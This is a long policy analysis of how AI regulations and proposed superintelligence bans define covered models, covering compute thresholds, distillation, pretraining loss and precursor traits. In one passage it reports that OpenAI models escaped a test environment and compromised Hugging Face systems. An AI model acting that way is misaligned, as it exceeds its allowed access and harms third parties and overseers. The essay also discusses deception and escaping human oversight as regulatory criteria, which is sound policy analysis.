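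| Years later | Operations needed for the same ability | Thresholds the model no longer reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | California, New York and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | Also the EU's for systemic risk and the Sanders-Casar pause |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | Also the MIRI agreement's |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^22 | Also the EU's for general-purpose models |

The sixfold rate is an estimate from past models, and it may not continue or apply equally to small and large models. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the developer would still need just 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, about a ninth of California's threshold. The 10^26 threshold also predates California's law, since President Biden's order used it in 2023.

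Fixed thresholds also have the opposite problem of covering more and more models, because developers have been buying more and faster chips. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to either cope with many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time.

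So the same compute threshold can become too low for one purpose and too high for another. Ordinary models start to exceed it, so a regulator who wants to supervise only the few most advanced models ends up covering others too. Developers also need less compute each year to produce a particular ability, such as help with a biological weapon, so a regulator worried about that ability can miss models that have it.

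Kumar and Manning also looked at a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Such a threshold would solve the first regulator's problem but make the second one's worse, because it would release models from supervision when competitors built larger ones, however dangerous the older models were.

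### What Anthropic's figures mean in California

In December 2026, Anthropic provided evidence that capable models need less compute than outsiders thought. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with under 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier of what AI could do. Kaplan added that many had used considerably less, and that recent growth in capabilities had come more from better algorithms than from extra compute.

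Anthropic seems to have expected otherwise. In March 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, reported Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model, but that future models would be much bigger.

California's SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, so some of the models might have exceeded the threshold after all if Kaplan's figures had left out reinforcement learning. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic clarified that the figures include it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

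On those figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026 are not frontier models under California's SB 53, even if they were among the best in the world at release. The law therefore does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report when it releases one of them.

Anthropic is probably still covered. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for larger models, and Vladimir Nesov, in a reply to backslashN, thinks the statement is consistent with the company's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue puts it in the class that must also publish a safety framework. It already publishes system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities and safety tests, so the public may lose little. The gap is more serious for a company that keeps every model below 10^26, because it would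 not be a frontier developer however capable its models were.

California could miss incidents involving models below its compute threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a controlled test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Mueller 2026, *What Corporate Counsel Can Learn From OpenAI Test Breach*). If a model below the threshold did the same, California would encourage its developer to report the incident, but SB 53 would not require it. The EU's lower threshold for systemic risk makes such a gap less likely there. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face incident reportable under EU law but warns that future incidents may not be.

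A Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, for example, would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, so it could be presumed to pose systemic risk there while falling outside California's law.

### Distillation

A developer can use a large model to produce a small one that falls below a compute threshold. In this process, called distillation, the small "student" model learns to imitate the answers or probabilities that the large "parent" model produces. The student can gain much of the parent's ability without repeating the parent's training.

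Suppose a developer trains a parent with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The parent uses 500 billion parameters for each token and writes a trillion tokens of text for the student. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because the parent is not learning anything:

2 × (5 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^12) = 1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The student has 20 billion parameters and learns from this text and nine trillion other tokens:

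6 × (20 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The developer must count both amounts, which total 2.2 × 10^24, toward the EU's systemic-risk threshold. It does not have to count the parent's 2 × 10^26, because the European Commission expressly excludes parent models' training. The student's total would therefore be less than a quarter of the threshold, although its parent's training compute was 20 times the threshold.

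It is practical to leave out the parent model's compute because a small company that trains a student on another company's model usually cannot find out how that model was made. It would also be odd to treat a simple classifier as a very large model because a very large model labelled its data. The Commission can still designate a student as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, but someone must first notice the student and test it, and the threshold was meant to avoid that work.

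When a student model trains on text generated by a parent model, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate that text only if the text is not public. It reasons that public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other text on the internet. A developer could therefore cut the student's total from 2.2 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing the trillion tokens, but this would also give the training data to its competitors. The total includes the compute for discarded text, so if the parent generates 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts.

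California's statute does not mention parent models or synthetic data. A student that starts with fresh parameters is probably a new model, not a modification of its parent, so its developer would count only the 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If the developer had made the student by removing parts of the parent and training the rest, the parent's original training run should count, and the student would be a frontier model.

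### Splitting the training

Splitting a long training run into shorter ones does little to keep a model under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, stops, and later continues with another 6 × 10^24, the European Commission adds the two together, which puts the model over the threshold. If a developer trains two models side by side and averages their parameters, the compute for both also counts toward the total.

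These rules apply in full only to the threshold for systemic risk. For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, so it excludes compute used to generate synthetic data.

In California, a single developer that splits its training also has to add the parts together, but two developers that divide the training between them might not. Suppose one company trains a foundation model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to a second, which trains it with 6 × 10^25 more. The finished model has been trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and appears to be a frontier model. But neither company has used more than 10^26 operations itself or intends to, so neither is a frontier developer. Read literally, the statute would cover the model but make nobody responsible for it. A court might disregard the arrangement if the two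 companies had planned it together, but it would have to go beyond the statute's plain wording.

The test in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill is whether a developer "trained" a system with more than 10^26 operations. The bill has no rule on splitting training, so a court would have to decide whether a second round counts as part of the first.

### Compute spent on using a model

More computation can improve a model's results after training as well as during it. A model with 100 billion parameters takes about 2 × 10^11 operations to write one token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14. If the model first writes a million tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about a thousand times as many operations. On a hard problem in mathematics or programming, the longer attempt may succeed where the shorter one fails. The model's training compute is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked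 only at training could not distinguish a company that allows its model a minute per problem from one that allows it a week.

Counting the computation used to run a model would be awkward, because the amount depends on customers as well as the developer. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill may count it by accident. In AGORA's copy, "computing power" includes the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. On a broad reading, a popular model could become an advanced system by answering questions. A model with 100 billion parameters that wrote a trillion tokens a day would reach 10^26 operations after 500 days, however much computation its training used. A narrower reading that counts only training is better, because the definition of an advanced system still requires that someone "trained" it with that much computing power. The sponsors could remove the doubt by deleting "deploy"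 and "run".

### The case for compute

Despite these gaps, legislators keep choosing compute. Its main advantage is that it can be estimated before a model exists, when no test of task breadth can work. A developer has to reserve chips and money before a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. EU law requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission expects providers to make this estimate before the main training run begins.

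Compute is also easy to calculate and less open to dispute than breadth, since two engineers with the same records should arrive at similar totals. The Commission likes that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number. A government also has some chance of detecting a large unreported training run, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity.

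Outsiders have a harder time checking the total without the developer's records, so a regulator that relies on compute needs the power to see them. Kaplan notes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained one generation of its Opus models with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but revised the guess sharply downward after Kaplan's disclosure. Forecasts of how many models will exceed a threshold are partly based on estimates like these, so the true numbers may be lower.

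The most careful supporters of compute thresholds claim only that they make a good first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using them to find models that may be risky, which regulators can then examine with evaluations and risk assessments before deciding what precautions are appropriate. A working group convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a similar view in its June 2025 report. It judged training compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's development costs, but thought that policymakers should combine it with other measures for most purposes and be able to change what the threshold measures as well as its value.

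SB 53 partly follows this advice by combining compute with generality and, for the heavier duties, with revenue. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets its threshold by compute alone, but uses it as a filter, with testing as the next step.

### Pretraining loss as an alternative

One candidate to replace compute is pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text at the end of pretraining. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to go past a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

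Loss has two advantages over compute. A more efficient training method lowers a model's loss even if compute stays the same, so a loss limit would still cover capable models as training became more efficient. Loss can also separate some narrow models from general ones. A compute threshold treats two models trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP the same, even if one has learned only from transcripts or chess games. That model will be bad at predicting legal, medical and historical texts, so a loss limit measured on varied text would exclude it.

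Kaplan welcomes the proposal but objects that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of ability without changing it. The figures from Kaplan's article in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, compare the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on an index that combines many tests of ability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
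|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also expects loss to become easier for developers to manipulate once it is a target. If regulators limit only pretraining, Kaplan expects developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which California addresses by counting the operations used for it. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model and auditors inside the companies.

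A further drawback of using loss in a legal definition is that it depends on the text used to measure it, so a regulator would have to choose a text and keep it out of every developer's training data. Even with a hidden text, a developer could easily raise its model's loss on purpose. A developer close to the limit might therefore have reason to make its model slightly worse at prediction before the measurement and better afterwards.

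### Who can change the numbers

Since any fixed number goes out of date, the power to change it matters about as much as the number itself.

| Threshold | Who decides | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU, 10^23 | European Commission | A revision of its own guidelines |
| EU, 10^25 | European Commission | A delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| California, 10^26 | Legislature and governor | A new statute |
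| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, 10^26 | Secretary of Energy and Congress | A rule, then a joint resolution that approves it |

The European Commission has the most freedom to change its thresholds. It can amend or withdraw its guidelines whenever experience shows a need, and it already raised the lower threshold tenfold between the draft and the final version. The higher threshold is set in the AI Act, but the Commission can adjust it by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. According to the Commission's FAQ, it must do so when changes in technology make this necessary. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators to the compute test.

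The Act gives some guidance on which way the threshold might change. Systemic risk depends on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission does not regard this as a fixed level. As the best models improve, the provider of a model just above 10^25 will have a better argument that its model is no longer among them, and the Commission will have more reason to raise the threshold. Until then, a provider can make that argument for its own model, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rely on its safety measures, because in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses the risk that the safeguards address.

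The word "frontier" in California's law suggests that the threshold should rise with the best models, but the law's concern with catastrophic risk suggests that it should fall as dangerous abilities require less compute. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due less than a month after Kaplan's disclosure, but the department can only advise, so the threshold will stay at 10^26 until the legislature changes it.

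The legislature may first consider larger changes. In November 2026 Governor Newsom released an expert group's recommendations for strengthening the state's AI safety laws. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include compulsory independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. If California adopts duties this heavy, an error in the threshold will harm companies and the public much more than it does under a law that mainly requires reports.

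The compute threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would be the hardest to change, but the Secretary of Energy could propose a completely new definition, including one with a generality condition that would exempt the carmaker. The bill would also require the secretary to send Congress a plan that accounts for gains in algorithmic efficiency, and to update it every year. Congress could then receive yearly explanations of why the threshold was wrong but lack the majority needed to correct it.

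Giving a regulator more freedom to set thresholds draws the opposite complaint. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced in 2026, would write much of the California and New York approach into federal law and permanently override the states. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*, an early analysis objected that the regulator could move the thresholds to target developers of open models. The blogger replies that no law can deal with catastrophic risks from open models while guaranteeing that it will never restrict those models.

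## Superintelligence bans: defining the forbidden system by what it could do

People who want to ban superintelligence worry about what the finished system could do, so their drafts define the forbidden system by its abilities rather than by the compute used to build it. The main drafts also limit compute, because nobody can test a system's abilities before it exists.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence, pause large training runs, and forbid any system that shows one of several warning signs. A narrow model can fall outside one of these rules and still fall under another.

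### How the definition changed in September 2026

Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence more broadly in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary dated 3 September, than they did when they introduced the Senate bill on 23 September. The later wording comes from their press release, as reprinted by Orlando Advocate.

| Element | Summary, 3 September | Press release, 23 September |
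|---|---|---|
| Performance | "Match or exceed" human performance | "Exceeds" human performance |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that need some modification | Covered if someone can "easily" modify them to reach that level | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

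*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes the bill's text much as the press release does, except that the performance test refers to most domains "or tasks". In both versions, a system is superintelligent if it meets either the performance test or the alternative test.

The clearest change is that a system now has to be better than people to be covered. An assistant that did every kind of office work only as well as a competent professional would fall under the performance test of 3 September but not the later one.

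Replacing "a broad range" with "most" also excludes systems that beat people in many fields but fewer than half. A prosecutor could prove "a broad range" by listing the fields in which a system does well, but to prove "most" they would also have to establish how many fields there are. On the ten-domain scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, six domains would be a majority. With the 19,500 task statements in the O*NET database, the prosecutor would have to remove the physical tasks and then test the system on thousands of the others.

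If the bill has also lost the phrase about easy modification, a model that needs only a little fine-tuning to become superhuman would be allowed under the performance test until someone fine-tuned it. That would be a serious gap, because fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training.

The change to the alternative test matters mostly for systems that influence people. A program that floods a country with convincing propaganda might undermine its government without being able to overthrow it. Even the later wording is odd, because it treats the fall of one government as a way of disempowering humanity, when coups throughout history have left other people in charge. A specialised hacking system that could paralyse the federal government might therefore meet the test, even if it could do little else.

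### Which human a system has to beat

Critics of such wording say it confuses human-level AI with superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), "artificial general intelligence" generally means AI that could equal human reasoning, and "superintelligence" means AI that goes beyond it. By that usage, the ban described in the 3 September summary would have prohibited artificial general intelligence under the name of superintelligence.

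Dropping "match" removed the most obvious form of the confusion, but some remains because the bill's definition, as reported, doesn't specify which humans a system has to exceed or by how much. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as the standard for general intelligence. A system slightly better than that adult in most domains would be a general intelligence by their definition and could be a superintelligence under the bill. The same system would fall far short of superintelligence if the bill's standard were the best specialist in each field.

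Other definitions more clearly exclude a good office assistant. In a petition quoted in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The physicist Max Tegmark gives the example of a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people.

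The sponsors have a reasonable defence of a lower threshold. A company could make thousands of copies of a system that equals the best human experts and run each one faster than a person can think. It might be too late to start enforcing a ban once a system outperforms everyone at everything. A definition as strict as the petition's would also let a developer claim exemption by pointing to a few tasks that people still do better. So the bill's coverage may be sensible even if its label is misleading. The sponsors could fix the label by naming the comparison group, which would also give developers a clearer idea of what they may build.

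### Warning signs that are enough on their own

The bill's restriction on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" is much broader than its definition of superintelligence. According to *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill defines these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, including deploying it inside the developer's own company.

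The list starts with the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and includes hacking into computers by getting around restrictions. Roll Call adds a system's ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

These descriptions contain no condition about breadth or compute, so the traits could catch some very narrow systems:

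| Narrow system | Trait it might display | Why a developer could object |
|---|---|---|
| A program that tries thousands of training settings and keeps the best | Accelerating AI research | It only searches options that people chose |
| A genome model such as Evo 2 | Uplift in the design of biological weapons | Using it for harm would still take a laboratory and expertise |
| A poker program that bluffs | Deceiving humans | Bluffing is part of the game |
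| A recommendation model that retrains itself every night | Modifying its own functions | It changes its predictions but not its purpose |

A judge would probably allow the poker program, because bluffing at cards could not lead to superintelligence. The genome model is a harder case. In their press release, the sponsors complain that AI can create "never-before-seen viruses", and researchers have used fine-tuned Evo models to create some, though these infect only bacteria. The outcome depends largely on how much help counts as uplift. A model that predicts which molecules are poisonous helps chemists avoid them, but someone else could use it to look for poisons.

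It is also unclear whether the six traits are a complete list or only examples. If any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence counts, the ban could grow to cover traits nobody has thought of yet, and developers would have to guess which.

The magazine Reason objects that the bill would outlaw models the leading companies already have. The sponsors said in September that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both traits. Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

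On the reported wording, Reason is probably right that the ban would cover the leading models of late 2026. A company could argue that a model which assists researchers has not automated research, because people still choose the questions and check the results. Casar's description partly supports that argument, since he spoke of AI developing new AI "instead of humans". But the bill also covers great acceleration, and a doubling would be hard to call minor.

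That may be what the sponsors want. According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. But the bill uses the phrase only once and never defines it, according to Reason. A developer's liability would depend instead on the meaning of "automate" and "greatly accelerate". Because the criminal penalties apply to reckless as well as deliberate violations, a company that knew its model might have a listed trait could not safely wait for a court to define those terms.

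Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would deal only with recursive self-improvement and might attract Republicans. Representative Ro Khanna plans a similar bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. Such a bill would avoid arguments about what counts as most human domains, but its scope would depend on how it defines self-improvement. A broad definition could cover a recommendation model that retrains itself every night, which improves itself in a sense but will never design a better AI.

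### The pause and the position of narrow models

According to The Standard, the bill's pause on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations would bar companies from deploying any they had not yet released. The pause also covers modifying and fine-tuning, so, read strictly, it would stop a company from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault, unless the bill makes an exception for repairs.

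Stan reports that once the pause ended, companies would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence to build or sell advanced AI. Developers would also have to submit plans before starting work and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

Neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release mentions an exemption for narrow models. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and praised AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The pause itself would not cover smaller models, such as the protein model ESM3 and the genome model Evo 2, which each used less than a quarter of the compute at which it begins. But it would apply to driving software trained with 10^26 operations, even if the software could only drive.

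The words "most domains" keep all of these models outside the performance test, but a model that displays a precursor trait could still be forbidden, however small it is. A medical research model could therefore be well below the compute threshold and still be illegal because it helps with designing pathogens. Its developer would need an express exemption or a lenient interpretation of "uplift".

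### Definitions that require several traits at once

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also defines superintelligence, but an AI must have all three of its listed characteristics to qualify. In AGORA's copy of the bill, the AI must be able to operate effectively on its own for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. An AI that someone could easily modify to have all three also counts.

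Sanders and Casar seem to have reused some of this language for their later ban. Their 3 September summary has the same phrases about easy modification and about matching or exceeding "human cognitive performance and capabilities". But they dropped Hawley and Blumenthal's requirement that one system have all three characteristics, so self-modification alone is enough to make a system illegal under the later ban.

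Hawley and Blumenthal could use a demanding definition of superintelligence because it only guides what the Department of Energy studies. Their bill's testing duty starts at 10^26 operations, whether or not a system is superintelligent. The department's testing programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and would draft options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation. An error in the definition would make the report to Congress less useful, but would not lead to anyone's imprisonment.

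Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different combination in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger lies in systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent at once, and that rules should get stricter as a system combines more of these properties. A protein model can be very intelligent in its field without being general or autonomous. Driving software is autonomous and skilled but can only drive. A chatbot that only answers questions is general and may be very capable, but a person decides what to do next.

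This definition is the most promising one for protecting narrow AI, because it still lets developers build powerful tools. They can make a system as intelligent as they like if they limit its generality or autonomy, so a developer of cancer drugs, for example, would lose very little.

Autonomy, however, is easy to add. A short program can give a chatbot a goal, pass its answers to other software, return the results to the chatbot and repeat the cycle for days. Someone who has never trained a model could turn a permitted system into a restricted one this way. A regulator using Aguirre's test would have to judge a general model partly by what others could attach to it, and still decide how much generality is too much.

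### What the MIRI agreement lets an accuser assume

Article II of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) draft treaty defines superintelligence as any AI whose cognitive abilities are so far above those of humans that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This wording is from the version published online with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI.

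The introduction to MIRI's paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty's definition is broader in one respect, since a system might be able to destroy humanity while still being poor at some cognitive tasks, such as writing comedy. The treaty's definition should exclude a tool that only designs viruses, because the tool could not plan or carry out an attack.

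No inspector could safely test for this ability. The treaty therefore relies on compute for everyday enforcement:

| Compute used in training | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Below the monitoring threshold |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Monitored |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited unless the treaty's technical body authorises it |

The drafters made these limits hard to evade through accounting. Developers can speed up training by using less precise numbers, so *If Anyone Builds It* counts either the operations in the format used or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Its hardware controls apply to clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

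Article II connects the compute limits to the definition with a presumption. AI development that breaks the limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Without the presumption, a country that accused the developer of the transcriber, which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, would have to show that the developer was aiming for a system able to destroy humanity. It would certainly fail, and it would struggle to prove the same about the chatbot's developer, who used the same amount of compute.

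With the presumption, the accuser has to prove only that the training exceeded the limit and that nobody authorised it. Both can be shown from records, or at least by counting chips and measuring electricity. The accuser doesn't have to prove the developer's aim, which is the hardest part to establish.

This goes further than shifting the burden of proof. When the EU presumes that a large general-purpose model poses systemic risk, the provider can present evidence against this. Article II contains no such provision. Even if the transcriber's developer proved that the system only transcribes, the treaty's presumption that the developer was pursuing superintelligence would still stand. The developer can argue its case earlier, when it asks for permission to train.

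The treaty includes a process for resolving disputes, which is meant to reduce unnecessary protective action between countries. A government could presumably argue there that the transcriber is harmless, but only as a reason for restraint, since the breach would not be in doubt.

A country would have some trouble copying the presumption into its criminal law. In the United States, for example, prosecutors have to prove every element of a crime, including any intention the law requires, and a judge cannot order a jury to assume it. Congress could avoid the problem by making unauthorised training above the limit an offence in itself, without reference to superintelligence. The result would be much the same for the developer of a large transcriber, but its conviction would be for the unauthorised training it had carried out.

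The presumption doesn't help the accuser when a developer stays within the limits. If an efficient new method produced a dangerous system with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and the developer had complied with the monitoring rules, other countries would have to rely on the treaty's broader prohibitions. *Article I*, from If Anyone Builds It, forbids developing superintelligence "by any means". Because nobody knows when further progress would produce it, countries must also prevent activities that "materially advance" towards it. Those phrases would cover the new method, but the accuser would again have to prove what the system could do or where the research was leading.

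If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its drafters are not well versed in international law and expect experts to review any real treaty carefully. The treaty could easily add a right to rebut the presumption for plainly narrow systems, though MIRI might answer that every such right gives dishonest developers a basis for argument.

### An AI researcher and a human-level generalist

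Two hypothetical systems show how these definitions differ. One is superhuman at AI research and poor at everything else. The other matches skilled professionals in every cognitive field but surpasses them in none.

| Definition or rule | Superhuman only at AI research | Human-level in every field |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders-Casar summary, performance test | Covered only if someone could easily broaden it | Covered |
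| Sanders-Casar bill, performance test | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Sanders-Casar bill, precursor traits | Covered | Covered, because it can do AI research |
| Hawley-Blumenthal definition | Not covered unless someone could easily broaden it | Covered if it is also autonomous and could modify itself beyond human control |
| Aguirre's three properties | Not the full combination, for lack of generality | Covered if it is also autonomous |
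| MIRI's definition of superintelligence | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| MIRI's training limit | Prohibited above 10^24 FLOP without permission | Prohibited above 10^24 FLOP without permission |
| Future of Life Institute petition | Not covered | Not covered |

The AI researcher is the harder case for anyone who equates narrow with safe. It may be narrow today, but its one skill is improving AI, so its owner could use it to build a system with all the abilities it lacks. A definition based on current breadth would classify it with the transcriber. The phrase "can easily be modified" might cover it, because the system could make the modifications itself. But a developer would dispute that months of automated research count as an easy modification.

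A system that is superhuman at AI research is unlikely to be narrow. AI research involves programming, statistics, reading papers and judging which experiments are worth running, and a system that was superhuman at all of these would probably be strong in several other fields. It might still fall well short of being superhuman in "most domains", but it would already be dangerous in the way the sponsors fear. The precursor rule deals with such a system better than any measure of breadth.

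Dropping "match" changed less than it seems to. The human-level generalist escapes the bill's performance test, but it can do whatever a skilled professional can, including AI research, hacking and deception. If it automates any of that work, it displays a precursor trait and is illegal anyway. The change mainly benefits systems that are broad but incomplete, such as an assistant that handles law and accounting well but has no useful skill in software or biology.

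Whether a system meets these definitions could also depend on how many copies of it are running. A single human-level generalist could hardly destroy humanity, but a hundred thousand copies working together around the clock would have the skills of a large and very determined organisation. If the copies count as a single system, they might meet the bill's alternative test and MIRI's definition, even though no copy is better than a human professional at anything. Tegmark includes clusters of AIs in his example of superintelligence, and a legislator who shares his concern would be wise to cover them too.

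### Whether the law can wait for the outcome

*The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, objects to definitions based on the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. If a law forbids whatever leads to human extinction, nobody can show that a system is covered until it has caused extinction, and by then no one is left to enforce the law. The law has to act on earlier conditions that make the outcome possible.

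The lawyer points out that other laws already do this. A company can break European data protection law through poor security, even if nobody steals any data. Under American export controls, supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended.

The lawyer also responds to a writer called TsviBT, who had asked whether vague definitions are a problem, given that legal systems use them constantly. The lawyer replies that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a similar mistake about superintelligence. The lawyer adds that companies learn to work around vague rules, as multinationals do when they arrange their taxes to stay just within the law, and that a ban they avoided 80% of the time would be worthless.

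The post uses as a model the thresholds that governments apply to nuclear weapons, such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, it suggests, only as illustrations, thresholds for a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

The drafts discussed here cover systems that *could* destroy humanity, and a system can have that ability without using it. The objection would be decisive against a law that applied only after extinction, but not against these drafts. It still raises a problem of evidence, because a court would need some way to establish that ability from tests of much lesser abilities. That is a strong reason to add other rules. Sanders and Casar have added some, and so has MIRI.

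The nuclear comparison helps the lawyer's case less than it appears to. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures as rough estimates of what someone would need to make a bomb. They can weigh the material, but there is no comparable way to measure deception. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, which people can count, but the post describes compute thresholds as a blunt substitute that companies will game. Its proposal is to define abilities as precisely as a weight in kilograms, and nobody has yet produced such a definition.

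Another reply is that any list of precursors can miss new routes, because legislators can list only the dangers they have heard of. A list from 2015 might have named systems that rewrite their own code and overlooked language models. A list from 2026 could overlook a group of specialised systems that become dangerous only when people connect them, or a training method that nobody has invented yet. Developers who know the list can also design systems to avoid it, which is what the lawyer wants to prevent.

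A definition based on what a system could do to people covers every route to superintelligence, including unknown ones. Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill takes this approach. Drafted by the nonprofit ControlAI and introduced by the MP Alex Sobel, it covers systems that could seriously damage the country's security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that the bill would also restrict precursors to such systems, and that bills of this kind very rarely become law.

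The British wording does not mention human-level performance or breadth, so nobody has to count the domains in which a system performs well. But it could cover a narrow system that is good only at disabling police and military networks. Its supporters might accept that, since such a system is a weapon, but the system isn't superintelligence in any ordinary sense. A separate British amendment, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defines superintelligence more strictly, as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system must meet all three conditions, so a hacking tool that stayed under its operators' control would fall outside the definition.

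A list of precursors and a general prohibition work best together. The list gives developers notice and inspectors something to test, while the prohibition covers what the list leaves out. Keeping the list current is easier in a treaty than in a criminal statute. MIRI's draft treaty lets the parties extend the range of dangerous activities as they learn more. Congress could let a department add to a statutory list in a similar way, but people facing 20 years in prison are entitled to know beforehand what is forbidden, so an addition could fairly apply only to what developers do after it is published.

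## Exemptions for narrow uses: named lists, official permission and limits on topic

A prohibition broad enough to cover unknown routes to superintelligence will also cover useful narrow systems, so its drafters need a way to allow them. They can let officials grant permission, list permitted tools in the law, or exempt software limited to one topic or function. The EU AI Act also excludes research on models before their release, whether the models are narrow or general.

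Two hypothetical models help to test these exemptions. One answers doctors' questions about diagnosis and treatment. Its developer made it by fine-tuning a general language model, so it can probably still write software and draft contracts. The other proposes molecules for new drugs and can do nothing outside chemistry. It gives each molecule a score,

S = E − T,

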